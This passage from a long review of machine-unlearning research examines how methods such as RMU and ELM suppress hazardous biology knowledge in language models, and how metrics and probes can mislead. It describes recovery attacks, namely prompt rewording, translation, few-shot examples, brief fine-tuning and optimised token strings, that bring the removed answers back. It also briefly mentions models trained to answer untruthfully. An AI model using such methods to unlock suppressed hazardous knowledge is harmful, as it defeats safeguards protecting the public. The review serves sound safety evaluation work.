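The formula suggests that the output breaks because the later layers, which learned to work with activations from real text, now receive a vector that corresponds to no text. If the push worked perfectly, every hazardous question would produce the same activations at that layer, so the later layers could not distinguish between them. The model would then favour the same letter every time and score about 25%. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to the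 features they carry. Gandikota and colleagues found that the size of the activations stayed abnormal through all the later layers after RMU. They suspect that this harms fluency, but they did not test the link.

CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, the general test. Li, Pan and colleagues also attacked a larger model, Yi-34B, with software that searches for a string of tokens to make the model give a chosen answer. They tried one question from biology and one from cybersecurity. The attack worked on the original model within 50 steps of the search, but the unlearned model was still writing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. The researchers read this failure as a sign of resilience, but a model that still had the knowledge and could not express it might also have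 written gibberish throughout the attack.

### Fluent ignorance

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a model that would write about the forgotten subject the way an uninformed person does. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), uses the model's own idea of how experts and novices write. For each token in a hazardous text, the software gets the model's probabilities three times: with no introduction, after an introduction that presents the writer as an expert, and after one that presents a novice. It combines them into a new target:

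P_new(token) ∝ P(token) × [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the change. Suppose only two tokens are possible, a technical term and a vague everyday word. The model normally gives the term a probability of 0.6, but 0.8 as an expert and 0.2 as a novice. The everyday word's probabilities, in the same order, are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the term's weight is 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the everyday word's is 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. After rescaling the weights to add up to one, the term has a probability of about 0.09. Further training then teaches the model to produce these new probabilities itself.

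For small models this was not enough to keep the text readable, so the researchers added training on fluent sample responses. Asked about the genomes of two virus families, the finished model began, "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant." The researchers also tried leaving the fluency training out, which gives the last row of this table. The last column shows how hard another language model found it to predict the text that each version wrote about the subject, and higher numbers usually mean less fluent text:

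| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | MMLU | Perplexity of its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| ELM without fluency training | 27.6% | 55.7% | 29.8 |

The version in the last row answered questions about the subject with gibberish. Its WMDP score is the closest to chance, so anyone who chose a model by that column alone would pick it as the most successful.

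### The same score for two different failures

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, separated the two kinds of failure by recording both whether each answer had the right form and whether it was correct. They gave the WMDP biology questions to Zephyr-7B and to unlearned versions of it, in the original wording and in several others. An answer had the right form only if the model's next token was exactly A, B, C or D. Refusals, explanations and gibberish all counted as the wrong form, and each received 25% credit, the expected score for a random guess.

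The original model scored 66.5%. After RMU, only 40% of the answers had the right form, and about 40% of those were correct. After ELM, 90% had the right form. Both versions scored about 30% overall. For RMU the sum is

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.31

Almost half of RMU's score therefore comes from questions it didn't answer. Nearly all of ELM's score comes from real answers, about 31% of which must have been correct for its total to be 30%. The overall scores are practically the same even though RMU mostly failed to answer and ELM mostly answered wrongly.

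Luck cannot explain why RMU did better when its answers had the right form. Forty per cent of 1,273 questions is about 500, and random guessing on 500 four-option questions would rarely score above 29%.

### Hidden knowledge or easier questions

Jang and colleagues take RMU's 40% as support for an earlier suggestion that unlearning may mainly suppress knowledge at the output. This is hard to reconcile with their other conclusion, that RMU is among the methods that remove knowledge robustly.

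The second conclusion rests partly on letter probabilities. If RMU left the model favouring the right answers but unable to write them, its letter probabilities should have scored much higher than its written answers. Jang and colleagues found that the two scores correlated closely across models and prompts, and that the letter probabilities were not meaningfully more informative.

A rough calculation with figures from Gandikota and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used letter scoring and got 30.5% for RMU. When an answer has the right form, the most probable token is a letter, so letter scoring and the text must agree. Those answers contribute 16 of the 30.5 points. The other 14.5 come from the 60% of questions with badly formed answers, so letter scoring gets about 24% of those questions right, roughly what guessing would give. This is only an estimate, because the two teams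 may have used different prompts or slightly different versions of the model. But it suggests that when RMU breaks the form of an answer, the letter probabilities no longer favour the correct option either.

Probes gave the same result. Jang and colleagues trained them on each layer's activations and recovered no meaningful information about the answers after RMU. Li, Pan and colleagues had found the same with CUT. But RMU works by disturbing activations, so it may have left knowledge in the weights that neither check could detect.

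The questions that the RMU model answered in the right form may also have been easier. A question with few specialist terms resembles the forget set less, so RMU may disturb the model's activations less on it, and a model may also be able to answer it from general biology or by ruling out implausible options. In that case, the 40% would show that RMU had failed to suppress the answers to some easy questions, and would be little evidence about the rest.

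A tester could easily check this by looking up the original model's score on only the questions that RMU answered in the right form. Suppose the original model scored 80% on those questions and 57.5% on the rest, for its overall score of 66.5%. Then the easier questions would be concentrated in the first group, and RMU would have halved the score on that group. The main text of the paper by Jang and colleagues does not include this comparison. It would also help to know how a similar model that was never trained on the subject scores on the same questions.

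Even if the questions were equally hard, bad form would explain only part of the drop. RMU's score fell from 66.5% to 31%, a loss of about 35 points. If RMU had answered every question in the right form and got 40% right, it would have regained only 9 of those points.

### A fluent model that still had the answers

ELM looked like a cleaner case of removing knowledge, since the model still answered in the right form but was usually wrong. Jang and colleagues then found that a simple prompt change that added no biology raised its score to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the points lost to unlearning. Letter probabilities and probes also recovered the answers. The prompt change had no comparable effect on the other unlearning methods they tested.

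The added text could not have supplied the answers, so the model must still have had much of the knowledge. ELM had trained it to behave like a novice on familiar kinds of text, and an unfamiliar prompt apparently did not trigger that behaviour. Fluent wrong answers are therefore no better proof of removal than gibberish. In their tests, Jang and colleagues recovered less knowledge from the model with broken output than from the one that wrote well.

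Of the eight methods they tested, four others (TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and a variant of RMU) also withstood the changes of prompt, but those models did worse on a short version of MMLU than before unlearning. The researchers point out that some of this apparent robustness may be a general loss of ability.

### Measuring fluency

Since a WMDP score cannot reveal broken output, researchers often report a measure of fluency next to it. Perplexity is the most common. For a text of n tokens it is

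PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

Researchers use perplexity in two different ways. One is to measure how well a separate model predicts text the unlearned model has written, as Gandikota and colleagues did using Llama 3.1 8B and outputs of up to 500 tokens. This tests the unlearned model's own writing, but it can reward repetition, because after a dozen copies of a word, another is easy to predict. That may explain some of their odd results, such as Llama 3 8B's perplexity falling from 9.1 to 4.1 after RMU, as if unlearning had made the model more fluent.

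Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, instead gave the models existing text to predict and divided the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before it. For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 1.0 on general text, about 100 on harmless text from neighbouring subjects and about 10,000 on the target text. Successful unlearning should cause some increase on the target text, since someone who knows no virology will be worse at predicting a virology paper, but that person can still predict the grammar and the ordinary words. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that knew nothing about language and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. If the original perplexity on the target text was around 10, RMU raised it to about 100,000, which is close to that level. Some other methods had ratios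 above 10³⁰, which indicate avoidance rather than ignorance because they are possible only if the model gives the correct tokens far less probability than blind guessing would. The ratio still does not measure what the model would write if asked a question.

A third measure counts how varied the text is. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, averaged the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences:

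H = −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

where f(k) is the share of all sequences in the text that are sequence k. A text that repeats one word has a single sequence with a share of 1, so H = 0. A text with 16 equally common sequences has H = 4. This catches pure repetition, but a random list of words would score very well. It can miss milder damage too. When the researchers asked about an invented author's first book, one unlearned model kept repeating a garbled version of her name, "Ameermunger". The method behind that model, gradient ascent, scored 4.67 on the forgotten material in a related test, and the best method scored 4.72.

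A judging model can rate answers more as a person would. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used one to rate answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant incomplete or gibberish. They asked Zephyr-7B 105 harmless questions built around keywords from the hazardous texts. The average rating fell from 7.8 to 4.5 after RMU, and 45.7% of the answers got a 1. They also trained a second model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. On 75 of these, 98.7% of the answers got a 1, but this is weak evidence about ordinary use because the search kept only questions the model had already failed. The model failed, for example, on a harmless question about how virology relates to other sciences. The same model had lost about one point on MMLU.

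However, a single rating from a judge mixes fluency with accuracy. A fluent answer full of errors and a half-coherent one that is mostly right might both get a 4, even though these are the two cases a tester most needs to tell apart.

### Metrics that count damage as success

Scores that measure forgetting can be wrong in the other direction, because broken output can get a perfect score. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to forget some of the invented authors in TOFU, a common unlearning test. They first used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the text being forgotten less probable. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model wrote "always" over and over. It scored 0.00, a perfect result, on all three standard metrics: the probability of the original answer, how much of that answer's wording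 the response shared (ROUGE-L), and a comparison of the probabilities of right and wrong answers.

Wang, Jing and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on TOFU, leaving out the authors to be forgotten. Its answers about those authors still had a ROUGE-L score of about 40%, because a sensible wrong answer shares many words with the right one. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model's output may be broken, beyond any loss of knowledge.

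In their second case, Li, Wang and colleagues used a gentler method, NPO, and asked the model which language another author writes in. The original answer was that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still stated the fact it was supposed to forget.

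Li, Wang and colleagues trace this to the rule that probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a model gives one sentence containing "English" a probability of 0.6, a rewording of it 0.3, and a sentence containing "French" 0.1. Training then lowers the first to 0.02. If the other two split the lost 0.58 in proportion to their original probabilities, the rewording rises to 0.735 and the "French" sentence to 0.245. The model still says "English" about 76% of the time.

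Rewording the question can have a similar effect. Wang, Jing and colleagues describe a model that named the wrong genre when they asked what an author was best known for, but the right one when they reworded the question slightly. To catch both kinds of error, Li, Wang and colleagues had a judging model rate each response from 0 to 5 on how natural it was and, separately, on how far its content had moved from the original answer. A response that repeats "always" fails on naturalness, and "She mainly writes in English" fails on content.

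### Separating targeted from general damage

TRIAGE, the framework by Ataee and Triantafillou, looks for damage inside the model. It uses three kinds of text: the target, neighbouring material that the model should keep, and general text. For each kind, the software measures how sensitive the model's prediction error is to each weight:

F(i) = average of (∂error/∂weight i)²

It then calculates how much the whole set of these values changed during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. Ideally the change is large for the target and small for everything else. Ataee and Triantafillou sort the results into four classes. These examples, one from each class, come from Llama 3.1 8B and WMDP. The accuracy columns show what share of its original accuracy the model lost:

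| Method and class | Change on target text | On neighbouring text | On general text | Accuracy lost, target | Accuracy lost, neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV (no effect) | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | none | none |
| RMU (partly localised) | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| DPO (mostly collateral) | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent (globally destructive) | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

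RMU was the only one of 12 methods in its class, and even it changed the neighbouring subjects almost as much as the target. Gradient ascent had a slightly larger effect on WMDP accuracy than RMU, but it had wrecked the model. (Its figure for general text varied widely between samples, but perplexity on that text also rose about a thousandfold.)

The most striking case is DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The model's perplexity on the target text rose by a factor of about 10³¹, so it could no longer predict text about the subject well, but it kept more than 90% of its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Someone who judged the model only by how well it predicted the text would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

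The comparison with general text also helps interpret failed attempts at recovery. When Ataee and Triantafillou retrained the unlearned models for a limited time, RMU regained about 27 percentage points on WMDP, while gradient ascent and two other destructive methods regained at most about one. The models unlearned with those three methods had collapsed and could hardly relearn anything, but a tester could mistake their low recovery for secure removal.

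Ataee and Triantafillou's framework is better at detecting a broken model than at showing what a working model still knows. They do not present their measure as proof of removal. A change in sensitivity can mean that the knowledge is gone, that something suppresses it, or that the model now expresses it differently. A method's class can also vary between models. RMU had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B but did mostly collateral damage to Zephyr-7B. Across the 12 methods, the internal gap between target and neighbouring text was almost uncorrelated with the same gap in accuracy (−0.13).

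### Removal and suppression

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of this confusion comes from the word "unlearning". They would reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely defined set of training data. Unlearning in this sense succeeds if the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without that data. Failing to output an answer is not enough, because the data can still influence a model that fails to answer. They say that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, and that methods like RMU obscure the model's internal representations.

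Gibberish counts against removal under this definition. A model never trained on the virology papers would still write English and make sensible guesses about viruses from the rest of its training data, so it is easy to tell apart from a model that produces nonsense when a prompt mentions a virus.

Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing a model from giving users hazardous instructions is often sufficient when the aim is only to control its outputs. A safety team with that aim may not care what a hypothetical second model would do. But Yoon and colleagues object to treating the missing instructions as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, especially when the result has to survive further training or other changes to the model.

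As with other hidden knowledge, this reply is strong for a model that stays on its developer's servers and weak for one that anyone can download. Even on a server, gibberish about virology is a problem for users with harmless questions, as Ko and colleagues showed. The reply also does not work for ELM, because any customer could change the prompt.

The stricter definition also has a limit as a safety standard. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a model retrained without the chosen data may still answer the question, because the same information often appears elsewhere in the training set. Unlearning could therefore meet their definition and leave the model just as dangerous. Developers who report successful unlearning need to say whether they mean that the data no longer influences the model, that the model no longer has the knowledge, or only that users cannot extract it.

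## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activations

Generated text and token probabilities come from the end of a model's calculation, so damage to the last layers can spoil both. A tester with access to the activations can use a probe to look for the answer earlier in the calculation.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can tell true statements about cities from false ones. The work takes four steps:

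1. Write several hundred statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Australia" (false).
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement.
3. Fit a small classifier that predicts from these activations whether the statement is true.
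4. Test the classifier on new statements.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1. If a statement gives h = (2, −1), then w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. If another gives h = (0, 1), then w·h + b is −0.5 and p is 0.38. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The language model's own weights stay the same.

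Real probes are much larger. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probes four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where h has 4,096 numbers. A probe of that size can usually fit 4,000 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its results on new examples are informative. Researchers often report these results as an AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

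With this method, the model only has to process text, so it does not need to be able to express an answer. The tester supplies the question and a candidate answer, and the classifier judges the answer. The result does not depend on whether the model would have replied with a letter, a refusal or gibberish. However, the tester needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models normally lack.

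### More knowledge inside than outside

Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to find out whether models hold more facts than they express. On their measure K, the share of answer pairs in which the correct answer outscores the wrong one, a model fully knows a fact if K = 1. They compared four ways of scoring answers:

- the probability that the model would write the answer
- the same probability, corrected for the answer's length
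- the model's own verdict, meaning the probability that it calls a proposed answer correct when asked to check it
- a linear probe on its activations.

Their example about the maker of the Volvo B58 bus shows how the last two can differ. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Model's own verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
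| BMW Group | no | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | no | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | no | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By the model's own verdict, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three of the wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K = 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. But K measures only the order of the answers, and the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so using it to classify each answer as right or wrong would have marked all six wrong.

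The full experiment covered the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers asked each model about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represented a musician. For each question, they collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers.

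To train the probe, they used 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. Had they included questions that the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject instead of which answer was right. (A model that writes only gibberish gives no correct answers to train on, so a tester would have to write them.)

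The probe gave a higher average K than the other three methods for every model and every type of question. The model's own verdict was always second best, so these models were better at checking an answer than at producing it. The probe's relative lead over the verdict averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

The probe had one advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled examples of the same four types of question, and the other methods were not. Part of its lead could come from what it learned about typical correct answers.

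### Answers that never appeared

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where sampling had failed completely, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once the researchers had added it to the sampled answers. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the added answer a probability below 1%.

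The probe is unlikely to have ranked the correct answer first by luck if the models gave many different wrong answers. With 100 wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct one first about 1% of the time. However, the added answer came from a database and the others came from the model, so the probe might have ranked it first because of its tidy form. Adding another question's answer in the same way, and counting how often the probe ranked it first, would test this.

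The finding is of little immediate use to someone who wants the answers. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added correct answers that were missing from the samples, but a user would not have those answers.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mismatch in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They drew 30 responses to each question and used a probe to choose one, based on the activations at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions that Mistral 7B mostly got wrong, or where its responses were split between two answers, the probe's choice was sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than its usual answer. Overall accuracy also rose on all three tests they tried, which matters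 more because almost any new way of choosing helps on questions where the usual answer is wrong. But this method can select only answers that the model has written.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A flexible classifier with enough training examples might learn to work out the answer itself, using the activations only to identify the words in the text. It could then give the right answer even if the model had not worked it out.

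Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "dog", for example, might always count as an adverb. The language model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

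selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three perform about equally well on the real task, but the larger network could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about the language model than the linear probe's 97.2%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious. Low selectivity does not show that the information is missing.

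The measure assumes that activations contain nothing that helps predict random labels, so any success on those labels must come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because one type of probe looked the least selective on a control task, while other results had suggested the opposite.

Testing on new facts gives a better defence than the word-labelling task had, because that task used the same words in training and testing. Training on other marriages cannot teach a probe whom a particular person married. But the probe can still learn to guess. If one record label is the right answer to many training questions, the probe may favour that label everywhere. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out questions with few possible answers, such as those about capital cities.

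A control can also preserve a suspected shortcut and remove everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

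### Easy questions and broken answers

Many probes predict whether a model's own answer will be correct, but some may only detect easy questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by using one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. Across three models, this in most cases worked about as well as using the answering model's own activations. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that one would succeed also helped predict whether another would.

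On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics. So only a small part of what these probes detect is specific to the model. This problem affects K less, because K compares answers to the same question, so difficulty is the same for all of them.

Superficial features of an answer can also reveal whether it is correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments. A damaged model may do the same, and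 a probe trained on its answers could learn only to recognise broken text.

Villuri and colleagues then removed this clue by supplying the conclusions themselves and asking only for YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. However, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964 on types of argument it had not been trained on.

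Much of that information was available without a probe. The logit for YES was always higher than the logit for NO, but the difference tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. This difference alone gave an AUC of 0.887. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as YES raised accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008. A tester who can see token probabilities should therefore check them before describing knowledge as hidden in the activations.

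A general tendency to say YES cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because it would add the same amount to the score of every answer to a question. That would leave the order of the answers, and therefore K, unchanged.

Some of the probe's success in the YES-or-NO test came from how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed. The best evidence that the model had used the premises came from false conclusions that swapped two roles but kept the same words. On these, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

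### Moving a probe to new questions

A probe that has learned a shortcut in one set of questions should fail on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely outperformed a method that used only the output logits. The probes transferred best between tasks that required similar skills, such as recalling facts.

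In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the shortcuts from the training data. They added the word "True" or "False" to each model-written answer and trained the probe to say whether the added word was right. Since each kind of answer appeared equally often with both words, an answer's length or style could not help the probe. It had to combine the added word with some sign of whether the answer was correct.

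They trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The AUC was 0.68–0.74 on one new set and 0.57–0.68 on the other. It was higher than with conventional training in five of six comparisons, and chance alone was very unlikely to produce any of the six results. The signal carries over to new questions, but at 0.57 it is too weak to be much use for judging any single answer.

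Poulis and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the layer. They trained probes on simple statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes did almost perfectly on the simple statements but got nearly every comparison between negated statements backwards. They had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country match, and a match makes a negated statement false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

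### Information that the model may not use

The information that a probe reads may be a by-product that later layers do not use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that we have to intervene in the network to find out which information it uses.

In an intervention, researchers change some activations during a run and see whether the output changes. One version, called patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching on an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the objects changed the model's answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the objects, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

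Language models show a similar separation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into features and compared how much each affected a true-or-false probe and the model's own answer. Many features that affected the probe had little effect on the model's answer, but some influenced both.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested directions that probes had found. They pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along each direction while the model processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured how the log-probability of the correct answer changed relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth, such as definitions or empirical facts, raised the correct answer's relative log-probability by 0.05 on average, which increases its odds by about 5%. A direction that distinguished true from false across every kind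 lowered it by 0.07. The interventions did almost nothing where the model had favoured the wrong answer, so they strengthened knowledge the model already expressed rather than bringing out hidden knowledge.

The strength of a probe's evidence depends on the claim being tested. If a developer says it has removed a fact from a model, a well-controlled probe that finds the fact is evidence against that claim, whether or not the model uses the fact. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model can help somebody carry out a dangerous procedure, since the fact may never reach the output.

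### What a failed probe rules out

If a probe finds the information in a test with good controls, that is evidence that the information is present. Failing to find it rules out only what that probe could have read at the layer and token the tester chose, so the information may still be present elsewhere or in another form.

The type of probe matters, for example. When Bhandari and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on questions about obscure subjects, a standard linear probe found no significant signal, but a small neural network reached an AUC of 0.65 on the same activations. Someone who used only the linear probe might have concluded that the model had no such information. But more flexible probes are not always better. For Qwen 2.5 3B on the same questions, a very simple linear method reached an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.57 for the neural network.

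A probe's accuracy also depends on its training examples. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 at detecting when a 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all kinds of examples together did well on every kind, so the information was present in the model's activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a model fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in some contexts. Probes on its later layers sometimes matched the false answers, but new probes trained in those contexts recovered the truth nearly as well as in other contexts.

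Probes cannot read knowledge that is in the weights but does not reach the activations, so failed probes could not show what knowledge RMU had left there.

A tester can make a negative result more informative by showing that the same probe succeeds when the information is known to be present. Villuri and colleagues did something close to this with a puzzle about an ant moving on a grid. Every wrong answer was the true end point of another ant's path, so the answers themselves gave no clue. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B reached an AUC of 0.70 after two or three moves, but only 0.58 after four to six. The first result shows that the method can detect a position the model has partly worked out, which makes it more credible that the model mostly failed to work out the end points of the longer paths. Neither result shows that the model would fail if it could write out the steps. For an unlearned model,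 the natural comparison is the original model, with a new probe trained in the same way on each.

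## When a few examples or brief retraining bring the answers back

A tester can look for knowledge that probes miss by giving the model a few solved examples or a little extra training, then repeating the test. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* with a Zephyr-7B model that had undergone RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. RMU had lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five texts raised it to 62.4%.

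Such a recovery seems to show that the knowledge had survived. The argument has three steps:

1. After the help, the model answers questions that it failed before.
2. The help was too slight to have taught the model those answers.
3. So the model had the knowledge all along.

Repeating the test settles step 1, so the argument is only as strong as step 2. A rise of 32.5 points on a test of 1,273 questions means about 414 more correct answers. Five texts cannot contain that many answers, but step 2 is still uncertain because help can also raise a score without supplying individual answers, for example by making the model better at taking tests. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many recovery tests cannot tell surviving knowledge from something the test added.

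### What each kind of help could teach

| Help | What it could teach the model |
|---|---|
| An instruction to reply with a letter | The form of the answer |
| Solved examples from another subject | The form, and habits for choosing between options |
| Solved examples from the same subject | Also some vocabulary and a few facts |
| An optimised prompt | Anything that the search for the prompt had access to |
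| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Fluency, and whatever the text happens to mention |
| Fine-tuning on text about the subject | The answers themselves, given enough text |

If help from the top of the table brings an answer back, the model almost certainly had it already. Failing to recover the answer even with help from the bottom is better evidence that it is gone.

### Solved examples from another subject

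As Foundation-Sec's results on CyberMetric showed, an instruction about format can change a score enormously without teaching the model anything about the subject. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) gave unlearned models slightly more help by putting five solved questions from another subject before each biology question. They also tried rewording or translating the question. Some models had been unlearned with RMU and others with LLMU, which makes the unwanted text less probable and is meant to leave predictions on other text unchanged. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, so scores could fall far below 25%.

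Five solved physics questions raised one LLMU model's score on MMLU's biology subjects from 7.4% to 25.9%. That is only what guessing would earn, so the score alone shows very little. But Doshi and Stickland also give the accuracy on the questions that each model answered. From this we can work out how many it answered, and how well it did on those it had not answered before:

| Model and help | Score before and after | Questions answered before and after | Accuracy on newly answered questions |
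|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr after LLMU, five physics examples (MMLU biology) | 7.4%, 25.9% | 16%, 48% | 57% |
| Zephyr after RMU, translation into Telugu (MMLU biology) | 9.7%, 29.8% | 25%, 96% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B after LLMU, translation into Hindi (WMDP biology) | 3.0%, 37.4% | 5%, 77% | 48% |

(The last column assumes that the model kept its earlier answers. The MMLU figures are approximate because the score is an average over several subjects.)

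The physics examples contained no biology, yet the model got about 57% of the newly answered questions right. The original model scored 64.6%, so much of its knowledge had probably survived. Translating into Telugu tripled the other model's score, but that model's new answers were right only about as often as guesses, so translation mostly got it to answer and brought back little knowledge. Both results come from the most effective of several prompts tried on each model, so luck may have added a little to the gains.

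### Could an optimised prompt contain the answers?

Łucki and colleagues used six WMDP questions to optimise a single string of tokens, with a software search much like the one that found the suffixes in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Putting the string before every biology question raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the string may have brought the answers with it, a problem they call information injection. They support this with an estimate in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 tokens can hold

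100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The answer to a four-option question takes two bits. By their calculation, getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right therefore takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

and the string has just enough room.

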